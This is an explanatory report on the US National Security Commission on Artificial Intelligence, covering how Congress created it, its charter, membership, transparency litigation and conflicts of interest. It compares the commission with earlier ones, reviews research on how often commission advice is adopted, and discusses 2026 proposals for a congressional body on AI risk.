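# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Commissions It Was Modelled On

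## What the NSCAI was and how Congress created it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary, independent body that advised the United States Congress and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national defense. Congress created it in August 2018. It published its final report on 1 March 2021 and closed on 1 October that year. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chairman. Many of the other commissioners held senior posts in technology companies or research institutes, including Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

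The NSCAI's well-known predecessors include the Hart-Rudman Commission, which reviewed American security strategy around the turn of the century, and the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on cyber policy, in the same 2018 law as the NSCAI. In 2026, people who want a new commission on the risks of AI cite these bodies as precedents. Their value as precedents depends on how closely the NSCAI followed the earlier commissions and on how its advice became law.

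### A body that can only advise

No statute defines a congressional commission. The usual working definition comes from the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress. Its report *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) applies the term to an independent body of several members that meets five conditions: Congress establishes it, it is temporary, its role is advisory, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. The definition excludes regulatory agencies and panels that a president sets up alone.

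Straus found 168 such commissions in the statutes of 1989 to 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) had counted only 107 for the years to 2016. The four additional years cannot explain the gap, because no Congress in the earlier count had created more than 14 commissions, so the two searches probably differed in scope. Of the 107 commissions in the earlier count, 85 studied a policy problem, 15 organized commemorations and 7 investigated past events. The NSCAI was a policy commission. It was also an agenda commission, which Congress creates to work out policy on a hard or new problem without a disaster having prompted it. The 9/11 Commission was a crisis commission, which Congress created after an attack to find out what had gone wrong and propose reforms.

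Commissions of either sort usually have no power to carry out their own recommendations. The Congressional Research Service points out that, in most cases, Congress has no duty to act on a commission's report or even respond to it. One exception was the commission on closing military bases that Congress set up in 1988. Congress bound itself to accept or reject that commission's list of bases as a whole, so that no member could save a base at home. It made no such commitment for the NSCAI's recommendations.

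A commission must instead rely on persuasion. Its members can give one subject the steady attention that legislators cannot spare, and they can take up problems that fall under several congressional committees. They may be prominent enough to attract press coverage, and a bipartisan membership makes their findings easier for both parties to accept. Critics say that legislators set up commissions to take credit for addressing a controversy without having to take a position on it, and then ignore the results. They also point to the cost, which has ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million.

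### The yearly defense bill

Most proposals to create a commission fail. In the Congress of 2015 and 2016, members introduced bills for more than 20 commissions, and Congress created six. Congress created the NSCAI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the bill that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending for the coming fiscal year (FY). Separate appropriations acts provide the money.

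The cycle starts with the President's budget request. For FY2020, the administration asked for $741.9 billion and Congress authorized $729.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act*. After the request, the House and Senate armed services committees each write a version of the bill in a stage called markup, with House subcommittees drafting their own parts. These drafts cover much more than weapons and pay. The House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2019) had sections on AI education for service members, fifth-generation telecommunications and grants for civics teaching.

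Members can then offer amendments on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments are allowed, and the chairman of the armed services committee can bundle many of them into a package with 20 minutes of debate. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018) records that on 23 May 2018 the House agreed to 49 amendments in a single package, including a new name for the Department of the Navy, a ban on federal purchases of certain Chinese-made surveillance cameras and a land transfer for a runway in Tucson.

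Negotiators from the two chambers then settle a common text, and each chamber votes on it before the bill goes to the President. For the FY2019 bill this took about six weeks. As the Congressional Research Service (2018) recounts, the Senate replaced the House's text with its own and passed it on 18 June. The negotiators filed a joint version on 23 July but had to file a revised one on 25 July. The House approved the revised version on 26 July and the Senate on 1 August.

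Sponsors of a commission favor this bill mainly because it reliably passes. During the House debate of July 2018, one member urged colleagues, in the Congressional Record, to pass it "for the 58th straight year". Few members want the bill to fail, so a small provision on a new advisory body can pass with it and needs no floor time of its own. Because the bill comes up every year, a proposal left out of one can return in the next, and Congress can use a later bill to fix a commission's charter, the law that sets its members, task, powers and deadlines. A commission can also time its advice to reach the committees while they are drafting the bill.

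### From H.R. 5356 to section 1051

Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging military threats, introduced H.R. 5356, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), on 20 March 2018. She proposed an 11-member commission with up to $10 million from the defense budget. It would deliver an initial report 180 days after enactment and a comprehensive one within a year, and close on 1 October 2020. The bill went to five House committees, whose subjects ranged from defense to education to energy. It died in committee at the end of the year (BillTrack50, *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, 2018).

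On 9 May, Senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's companion bill, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), or S. 2806. It proposed a 15-member commission with a wider remit that included workers displaced by AI, theft of intellectual property and police use of AI. The bill did not advance beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

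By then Stefanik had a second route, which did not need the agreement of the five committees that held H.R. 5356. With James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, she offered the commission as an amendment to the FY2019 NDAA. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 5515—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) lists it as number 516. The two sponsors filed it after the 17 May deadline, but the committee still let it go to the floor. The House passed the defense bill on 24 May. The commission survived negotiations with the Senate and became section 1051 of the final law, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). President Trump signed it on 13 August, less than five months after Stefanik's first bill.

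The enacted mandate, which the commission quoted in full in its *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), differed from both bills. Negotiators kept the Senate's fifteen members and its instruction to consider how AI would evolve and how to manage it. They dropped the Senate's items on displaced workers and policing, as well as an item in both bills on protecting the privacy and security of data. The final list mentions defense where the two bills had mentioned economic security, and most of its items are expressly limited to national security and defense. These limits were loose in practice, since Congress also asked about research investment, incentives to attract talent, and any other matter that the commissioners thought relevant to the common defense.

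The sponsors described the problem mainly as one of competition. Stefanik told FedScoop, in *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*, that the country had to become the global leader in AI for its security and economy, and that the commission would identify the nation's needs and recommend a direction. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (2018), Ernst spoke of Russia's and China's progress. Cortez Masto also wanted to stay ahead of China, but she wanted "guardrails" as well, to ensure that the government used AI responsibly. The mandate did cover risk, in items on ethics, the law of war and military escalation. But in these statements, none of the three sponsors gave accidents or a loss of human control over AI as a reason for the commission, so a commission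 on AI risk modelled on the NSCAI would have a different purpose.

### Thirty months to a final report

| Date | Event | Months since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | The President signs the FY2019 NDAA | 0 |
| March 2019 | First meeting | 7 |
| 4 November 2019 | Interim report | almost 15 |
| December 2019 | The FY2020 NDAA extends the commission | 16 |
| March 2020 | First quarterly recommendations | 19 |
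| July 2020 | Second quarterly recommendations | 23 |
| October 2020 | Second interim report, with third-quarter recommendations | 26 |
| 1 March 2021 | Final report | 30½ |
| 1 October 2021 | Closure | 37½ |

The NSCAI took seven months to hold its first meeting, which was an ordinary delay. Straus warns that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices may take six months or more. The first schedule was unrealistic, because both 2018 bills had asked for an initial report within 180 days of enactment. That deadline would have fallen in February 2019, before the commissioners had met.

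Congress dealt with this through the next defense bill. In June 2019 the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities proposed moving the NSCAI's reporting deadlines back by 180 days and its closing date from October 2020 to 1 March 2021. The same draft included an extension for the Solarium Commission. The final law gave the NSCAI more time, making its report due in March 2021 and keeping the commission open until October. That left the commissioners seven months to argue for their recommendations while Congress worked on the FY2022 bill.

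The interim report of November 2019 set out seven principles on which all the commissioners agreed and 27 preliminary judgments, grouped under research, government use of AI, talent, protection of American technology, and international cooperation. Most of the judgments were about moving faster. The commissioners thought, for example, that federal research funding had fallen behind and that bureaucratic inertia was holding back the defense and intelligence agencies. But they also thought that American diplomats should be open to cooperating with China and Russia on AI safety and on keeping AI from upsetting strategic stability. Ethics became a sixth heading in the following months.

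The NSCAI made its first concrete proposals in March 2020, in a memo that offered steps the government could take in the near term and included bill text in an appendix. This was the first of its quarterly memos, which were the commission's own idea. At a hearing in September 2020, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Langevin praised the commissioners for going beyond the initial and annual reports that the law required. By then the House had put provisions based on the first memo into its version of the FY2021 bill.

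The memos eased a dilemma that Straus describes in designing a commission, which is that a short deadline can spoil the work and a long one can make the advice late. Congress received the first recommendations 19 months after enactment and 12 months after the commission's first meeting. The final report came 30½ months after enactment and 24 months after that meeting. Without the memos, the FY2021 bill would have passed before the commissioners had recommended anything in detail.

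### The final report

The final report ran to 752 pages, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). Its first part, "Defending America in the AI Era", dealt with warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff in government, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. The second, "Winning the Technology Competition", covered talent, research, intellectual property, microchips, the protection of technology and relations with allies. The commissioners mainly warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the world leader in AI. At the September 2020 hearing, Schmidt had told the House Armed Services Committee that China was no longer a "near peer" in AI but a peer, perhaps a year or two behind. The commissioners wanted the Defense Department and the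 intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, this meant giving troops basic digital skills and the computing infrastructure and software to use AI throughout their training and operations.

The commissioners' largest request was to double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, which would have brought it close to the level of spending on biomedical research. They also asked for a new accredited university, the Digital Service Academy, which would subsidize students' education in return for a period of government work. They proposed giving a green card (permanent residence) to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI from an accredited American university. They also recommended mandatory risk assessments for federal AI systems, an independent auditor, a larger role for the government's privacy and civil liberties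 board, and a task force to propose legal restrictions on the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that had sued the commission over access to its records, welcomed these safeguards. But in the title of its response, *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits on AI* (2021), EPIC drew attention to the lack of binding limits, which the commissioners had left for the task force to work out.

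## What the founding documents share and where they differ

Of the four commissions in the table below, only Hart-Rudman had no statute of its own. Secretary of Defense William Cohen chartered it in 1998 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which governs outside groups that advise the executive branch. President Clinton and House Speaker Newt Gingrich backed it. Congress neither established Hart-Rudman nor chose its members, so it does not meet Straus's definition of a congressional commission. Congress wrote the other three charters into larger bills.

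| | Hart-Rudman | 9/11 Commission | Solarium Commission | NSCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Secretary's charter, 1998 | Intelligence Authorization Act for FY2003, title VI | FY2019 NDAA, section 1652 | FY2019 NDAA, section 1051 |
| Branch of government | Executive | Legislative | Not specified | Executive |
| Members | 14, all named by the Defense Secretary | 10: a chair named by the President, nine others by party leaders in Congress | 14: four by virtue of their office, ten named by party leaders in Congress | 15: three named by cabinet secretaries, twelve by committee leaders |
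| Serving legislators or officials | None | Excluded by law | Four of each | None |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoena | Subpoena | None |
| Original deadline for main report | Early 2001 | 18 months after enactment | 1 September 2019 | One year after enactment |
| Money | Defense Department funds | $3 million at first, $15 million in the end | Defense Department funds | Up to $10 million of Defense Department funds |

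### Standard clauses and slipping deadlines

The three statutes share a good deal of standard text. Each divides the appointments between the parties, sets a date for a report and provides for the commission to close. Straus found that nearly all commission statutes set a deadline for the final report, and most also fix an end date.

Congress has set very different deadlines for its commissions, giving one on the cost of higher education less than six months and one on antitrust law at least three years. All three statutory commissions in the table needed longer than their charters first allowed. Congress gave the 9/11 Commission 60 extra days, and the Solarium Commission reported in March 2020, six months after its original date. Congress routinely handles such extensions in the defense bill. The House's FY2027 version had a section on the reporting deadline of a commission on the Afghanistan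 war, and one member proposed to strike it and keep the existing date.

The NSCAI missed its first deadline partly because Section 1051 set it at 180 days from enactment, when the commission had no members. The commissioners delivered their initial report on 31 July 2019, after 352 days. They had appointed most of their staff of about 20 only by late April. The report is four pages long and mostly describes how the commissioners had organized themselves, with four working groups and three special projects. The text survives in EPIC's *Index of Exhibits*, a set of documents that the civil liberties group filed in its lawsuit against the commission.

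Straus points out that counting a commission's deadline from its first meeting makes the commissioners' working time more predictable but the date of the report less so. The date probably matters more for a commission that hopes to reach the committees while they are drafting the annual bill.

### Who appoints and who serves

Section 1051 let the Secretary of Defense appoint two of the NSCAI's 15 members and the Secretary of Commerce one. In each chamber of Congress, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees each appointed one of the other 12. Each party therefore made six congressional appointments, and the administration's three gave the President's party nine of the 15. The 9/11 charter was stricter about partisan balance, allowing no more than five of that commission's ten members to come from one party.

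Having committee leaders make appointments may have mattered more than these numbers. Party leaders in the House and Senate made the congressional appointments to the 9/11 and Solarium commissions. The NSCAI's congressional appointments came from leaders of the committees that would later receive many of its proposals, so those leaders had some reason to take an interest in what their appointees recommended.

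No serving legislators or agency heads sat on the NSCAI, whereas the Solarium Commission had four legislators, four executive branch officials and six outsiders. The officials, who held their seats because of their jobs, were the deputy secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the principal deputy director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI. Each chamber supplied one Republican and one member of the Democratic caucus. Senator Angus King, an independent in that caucus, and Representative Mike Gallagher served as co-chairs. James Langevin, who had co-sponsored the amendment that created the NSCAI, was also a member.

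Seating serving officials and legislators on a commission lets it hear the agencies' objections before it reports, and the legislators can introduce the resulting bills themselves. But it also makes the commission somewhat less independent, because officials are badly placed to judge their own departments. The 9/11 charter excluded anyone who worked for federal, state or local government, which made sense for an inquiry into what government had done wrong. The NSCAI was not investigating anyone, so it had less need for that independence. Because it had no legislators as members, its commissioners had to find a sponsor in Congress for every proposal.

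The charters also differ on subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. The 9/11 Commission could issue one if its chair and vice chair agreed or if six members voted for it. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration and the Defense Department when it thought they were holding back records. The Solarium Commission also had subpoena power, although its task was to devise a strategy. Hart-Rudman and the NSCAI could only request documents and testimony.

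The NSCAI does not seem to have had this problem. Its members and staff received more than 100 briefings between March and July 2019, some of them classified, and they told Congress that other government offices had given them "exceptional cooperation". But those offices had little to fear from a commission that wanted them to do more with AI. A commission that had to find out what a company knew about a dangerous system could not count on the same cooperation.

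### The EPIC lawsuit

Section 1051 established the NSCAI "in the executive branch" and called it an independent establishment of the federal government. Straus explains that some charters specify a branch because a commission's place can otherwise be unclear, especially when both branches appoint members. The wording also determined how much of the NSCAI's work the public could see.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of executive agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires the advisory bodies it covers to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish their papers. Both laws have exceptions for classified material. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the commission's records under both laws on 11 September 2019 and sued in federal court in Washington later that month. Until then, the commissioners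 had held their full meetings in private and issued short press releases afterwards.

The government's lawyers argued that the NSCAI was not an agency under FOIA, because it could only give advice. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this on 3 December 2019. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to describe the commission. Earlier courts had asked whether a body had substantial authority of its own, but they developed that test for units close to the President, such as White House offices. McFadden saw no reason to apply it where the statute was clear.

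The government then argued that FACA did not apply because an agency could not also be an advisory committee. Older rulings that treated the two categories as mutually exclusive gave this argument some support. McFadden ruled against the government again on 1 June 2020. He found that the commission met FACA's definition because Congress had created it by statute to advise the President as well as Congress, and that nothing in either law stopped a body from being both an agency and an advisory committee. Congress had written a FACA exemption for the 9/11 Commission but not for the NSCAI.

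The commissioners began holding public meetings in July 2020, more than a year into their work and after they had published their interim report and first set of recommendations. EPIC therefore won access to the meetings where the commissioners settled their final advice, but not to the earlier discussions that had set the direction of the work.

Such a body has a reasonable case for privacy, because commissioners may speak more freely and change their minds more easily when no one is recording their positions. The case is weaker when some commissioners have money at stake in the result.

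### Commissioners whose companies sold AI

Five of the fifteen commissioners worked for or advised companies that sold AI or the computing services behind it. EPIC's exhibits list Schmidt as a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Andrew Moore as the head of AI at Google Cloud. Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. Two others invested in technology. Chris Darby led In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm.

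All of these companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI, and the commissioners urged it to buy quickly. "There is a race on," Catz said after the second meeting, in May 2019. In December 2022, fourteen months after the commission closed, the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares in a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The contract shows how much money the companies had at stake, but it is not evidence that the commission influenced the award. The department had been trying to buy a large cloud system since before the commissioners first met.

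The criticism of Schmidt was more personal. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. During the same period he was asking Congress for a steep rise in federal spending on AI. CNBC said it had found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule.

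Schmidt's defenders can say that expertise was the point of the commission. Many of the people who knew how to build and run large AI systems in 2018 worked for a few companies, and a panel without them would have known less about its subject. Section 1051 also treated the commissioners as federal employees, which made them subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest.

But that law mainly covers "particular matters", such as a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry. Advice on broad policy, such as how much the country should spend on research, usually falls outside it. Part-time advisers also tend to file their financial disclosures confidentially, so the public cannot check them. A commissioner could therefore follow every rule while recommending policies that would raise the value of his own holdings. The critics' better argument is that the rules allowed this.

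The 9/11 Commission sat in the legislative branch, which exempted it from FOIA but subjected its members to stricter financial disclosure. President Bush chose Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, as its first chairman in November 2002. The Senate's ethics committee took the view that members had to follow Congress's financial disclosure rules, and Kissinger stepped down within weeks rather than reveal his consulting firm's clients.

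### What later drafters changed

Congress reused much of the NSCAI's mandate in December 2021, when it created a commission on biotechnology through section 1091 of the FY2022 NDAA. The charter, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, like the NSCAI's mandate, calls for a review of the "methods" and "means" needed to advance a technology for national security. It also covers similar topics, including competitiveness, foreign investment, research, the workforce, military risks and ethics.

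The biotechnology commission's founding statute differs from the NSCAI's much more in structure than in mandate. It places the commission in the legislative branch, where FOIA does not apply. It gives all twelve appointments to members of Congress, six to each party, and reserves four of the seats for sitting legislators. The NSCAI elected its own chair, whereas the chairs of the two armed services committees jointly choose the biotechnology commission's chair, and the senior minority members choose its vice chair.

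Several clauses deal with delay. The timetable starts 30 days after enactment, and anyone who fails to make an appointment within the next 45 days loses the right to make it. The clauses give the commissioners two years to write their final report, with an interim report due after one year. The commission then stays open for another 18 months, compared with seven for the NSCAI, so the commissioners have time to promote their recommendations through at least one full defense bill.

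The new schedule did not prevent a late report. *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, from the office of Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who chaired the commission, dates the final report to April 2025, more than a year after the charter's original deadline. The commission's *Establish the Office of Global Competition Analysis and Include Foresight Capabilities* describes the four members of Congress who served on the commission as the "catalyzing force" for the mission, but this is the commission's view of itself and is little evidence of whether Congress adopts more of its advice.

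The charter makes a smaller change on conflicts of interest. It applies the ethics rules for congressional employees to the commissioners, forbids gifts of money to the commission and allows a member to be removed for cause if three quarters of the members agree. It does not exclude people with investments in the field, and Schmidt took one of the outside seats.

A commission with seats for legislators fits more easily in the legislative branch, because the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding office in the executive branch. This gave the drafters a good reason for the move, which may also have been a response to the EPIC rulings of 2019 and 2020.

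Not all later proposals have followed the biotechnology model. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) for a commission on advanced robotics copied its method of choosing a chair. But Representative Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would place a commission on quantum computing in the executive branch as an "independent establishment of the Federal Government". EPIC won its FOIA case on that wording. A court that followed McFadden would probably have to open the quantum commission's records too, unless the rest of the charter provided otherwise.

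Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, went furthest in the other direction. Her June 2026 amendment would create a standing commission on emerging technology in the legislative branch, with a member of Congress as its chair. It would exempt the commission from FOIA and FACA and require the commissioners to supply proposed statutory text with their recommendations, which the NSCAI had done on its own initiative.

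The body would be permanent, so it would not count as a congressional commission under Straus's definition. It could advise on a new technology without waiting for Congress to pass a charter and for a new staff to assemble. The NSCAI did not have most of its staff until more than eight months after its charter became law. But the exemptions would remove the tools EPIC used to open the NSCAI's meetings, and a permanent body would have more time to develop close relations with the industries it studies. Disclosure of members' financial interests would matter more than it did for the NSCAI.

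Houlahan's amendment apparently never reached a vote in the House. It does not appear among the more than 300 floor amendments to the FY2027 defense bill in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, although that list skips one number. Lawler's is also missing. The House was open to creating some new bodies, since it accepted by voice vote a package that included a board to review government records on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UFOs).

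The House passed the 2027 defense authorization bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), while Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war with Iran and the growth in defense spending. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the voter identification bill.

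The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the armed services committees over the defense bill on 6 October, the date of its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Negotiators can still add a commission to the final text. But the NSCAI's sponsors chose the defense bill because they could rely on it to pass with little partisan conflict, and in 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

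## What the record of past commissions shows about adoption

A charter can settle who serves on a commission and when it reports, but the government can still ignore its recommendations. The NSCAI's commissioners heard about this risk from Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, and Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official with a doctorate on disaster commissions. The two sent them a memo on 11 January 2019 and briefed them on 11 March, the month of the commissioners' first meeting. In *What Makes Commissions Successful*, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) told the commissioners to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations.

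The memo is the most direct evidence that the NSCAI studied its predecessors. It is weaker evidence that the commissioners followed their example, because the government blacked out the specific advice on staffing, coalition building and reports before releasing the memo to EPIC. Kirchhoff was not a fully independent adviser, since he was also working for Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the NSCAI's chairman. But the adoption figures came from Tama's earlier academic research.

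### How often governments act

Tama studied all 55 national security commissions that Congress or the executive branch created between 1981 and 2009. He checked whether the government adopted the recommendations each report emphasized most in full, in part or not at all within two years. He also compared agenda commissions with crisis commissions, among which he included those formed after a government scandal. The table applies his rates to a commission with 20 main recommendations.

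| Outcome within two years | Crisis commissions | Out of 20 | Agenda commissions | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | 56% | 11.2 | 31% | 6.2 |
| Adopted in part | 15% | 3.0 | 17% | 3.4 |
| Not adopted | 29% | 5.8 | 52% | 10.4 |

On average, a crisis commission could therefore expect about 11 of its proposals to be fully adopted, and an agenda commission about six. Tama and Kirchhoff stressed that agenda commissions varied widely.

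In his 2011 book *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama attributed the gap to the way a crisis changes politicians' incentives. A disaster makes existing policy unpopular, so they need a proposal that both parties can accept, and a unanimous report from a prestigious bipartisan panel gives them one. Without a disaster, those who benefit from existing policy can usually block change. Tama also found that commissions did better if the executive branch had created them, because it could appoint members faster and the panels were less polarized. Narrow mandates also helped because they made it easier for members to agree. The NSCAI was at a disadvantage on all three counts, because Congress created it without a crisis and gave it a broad mandate.

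The memo was more encouraging than the book. Tama and Kirchhoff wrote that a commission's success depended at least as much on its own work as on outside circumstances, and they urged the commissioners to view their task broadly. Advisers to a new commission have good reason to stress what its members can control, but Tama's own statistics gave more weight to the crisis.

Some later accounts say Tama studied 51 commissions. One is *Recipe for Success* (2025), a history of the Solarium Commission from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Both numbers are correct, because Tama's book covers the 51 commissions that had reported by the end of 2006, and he later extended the data to commissions created up to 2009.

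### What the percentages leave out

An adoption rate counts a new government department and a new annual report equally. A commission can also raise its rate by recommending what agencies already plan to do. Even when the government adopts an important proposal, it might have made the same change without the commission.

Governments tend to change something after a disaster whether or not they have appointed a commission, so part of the 25-point gap in full adoption between the two groups probably reflects the crisis itself. Tama controlled statistically for other differences between commissions, but this cannot show what a government would have done without a particular report.

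Interviews can sometimes show that a commission caused a reform, though few recommendations have such good evidence behind them. President Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in February 2004, after American inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Many observers expected it only to shift blame from the White House to the intelligence agencies. It made 74 proposals in March 2005, including one to combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions. The FBI's director opposed the merger, and the White House had not considered so large a change before the report. Bush ordered the merger anyway, and officials told Tama that it would not have happened without the commission.

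### Hart-Rudman and the 9/11 Commission

In early 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Most politicians saw no urgent need for it, and Tama found that the commission had very little impact before the attacks of 11 September. Afterwards, its plan helped to shape the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002.

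Congress acted within two years of the report, so Tama's method would count the agency as a success for an agenda commission, even though it took a crisis to make Congress act. If crises also helped other agenda commissions, 31 percent overstates how often such commissions succeed when no disaster follows.

Politicians paid attention to the 9/11 Commission from the start. It reported in July 2004, during a presidential election campaign. That December, Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created the post of director of national intelligence. Tama attributes the commission's influence to the scale of the attack, the unity of its Republican and Democratic members, and their persistence in promoting their proposals.

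The members of the 9/11 Commission kept pressing for its recommendations after it closed. They set up a private group, the Public Discourse Project, which issued report cards on the government's progress. The December 2005 report card included five Fs and twelve Ds, so even the most influential of these commissions had many proposals outstanding 16 months after its report. Congress passed a second law based on the commission's recommendations in August 2007, too late to be included in a count of proposals adopted within two years.

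### The Solarium Commission

The Solarium Commission is the best counterexample to Tama's pattern. Congress created it, like the NSCAI, with a broad subject and no particular crisis behind it. FDD reports that the government carried out 58 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations, in full or in part, within two years of its March 2020 report. The comparable average for agenda commissions in Tama's study is 48 percent.

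The Solarium commission's lead in adoption is smaller than it looks. Tama counted only the most prominent recommendations, which may be harder to adopt than the minor ones included in the Solarium figure. FDD also houses the successor project that tracks the commission's proposals, and it counts some that are only close to completion as partly implemented. The commission clearly did well for one formed without a crisis, but its adoption rate can't be compared precisely with Tama's figures.

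Its members and staff worked mainly on making their proposals easy to enact. They turned 54 of the 82 proposals into more than 250 pages of draft legislative language that legislators could insert directly into bills. They held more than 300 interviews and took part in more than 160 meetings and briefings with industry leaders. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, estimated that 30 percent of the recommendations came out of this outreach. The staff also tested rival strategies in a tabletop exercise modelled on one President Eisenhower held in 1953 to choose a policy toward the Soviet Union. The two co-chairs attended every meeting, according to one adviser, and encouraged members to argue over specific proposals before agreeing on a report.

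After publication, the commissioners spoke at more than 80 events and prepared a guide for the incoming administration. Their seats in Congress may have helped most. James Langevin chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and Angus King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose policy staff Montgomery had once led. Langevin and King could press for the commission's proposals while the committees were writing the defense bill.

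FDD counts 22 Solarium provisions in the FY2021 NDAA, which Congress passed nine months after the report. A figure of 26 also circulates. The counts may differ because one recommendation can become several sections of a law, and because the commission also drafted legislation for papers it published after the main report. The lower figure is safer to use. Agencies still have to carry out the provisions after Congress passes them. Less than a year after the report, FDD counted 22 percent of the recommendations as fully implemented, or about 18 of the 82. By 2025 the share had reached three quarters.

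The commission was also lucky. The parties had not yet divided over cybersecurity, and the pandemic disrupted normal lobbying just as committee staff were looking for material for the defense bill. FDD relied heavily on interviews with the commission's own members and staff, who may overrate their methods. Draft legislation probably did help, because it saved congressional staff work at a busy time. But the success of one commission is not enough to determine how much each method contributed.

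The biotechnology commission, which also had legislators among its members, has a shorter record. It published 49 recommendations in April 2025, and that December the FY2026 NDAA included versions of several. One provision restricted federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The commission can claim only part of the credit, because legislators had introduced a bill with the same aim, the BIOSECURE Act, in January 2024. A count of the recommendations adopted within two years cannot be complete until April 2027.

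### Two proposals for Congress

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, wants Congress to create a commission on AI risk. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposed on 23 October that it deliver an initial report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

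- What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities does it need to build?
- What responsibilities should fall on those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird wants the government to require safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the commission.

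Baird's plan would put committee leaders on the commission, where they could take its proposals straight into legislation. Solarium staff valued this feature most. Outside experts would add knowledge and independence. Tama and Kirchhoff warned that agenda commissions struggle when vested interests defend existing policy, so it might also help that leading AI developers are now asking for regulation. But a company can favor regulation in general and still fight a rule that would cost it money. Giving developers seats would also repeat the NSCAI's conflict of interest in a more serious form, because these commissioners would advise on rules for their own companies. Tama also found that narrow mandates work better, and Baird's four questions cover most of AI policy.

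The Center for American Progress, the think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has a competing proposal. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called for a temporary committee of members from both chambers to deal with automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but much less certainty about how much it would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. The report still favored some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures.

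The case for a committee is that its members can introduce and vote on bills themselves, without an outside sponsor. Congress can also create a joint committee by a resolution that does not go to the President. This matters in 2026 because a new commission would normally need a statute, and President Trump has threatened not to sign other legislation. Automated research is also a narrower subject than AI risk as a whole.

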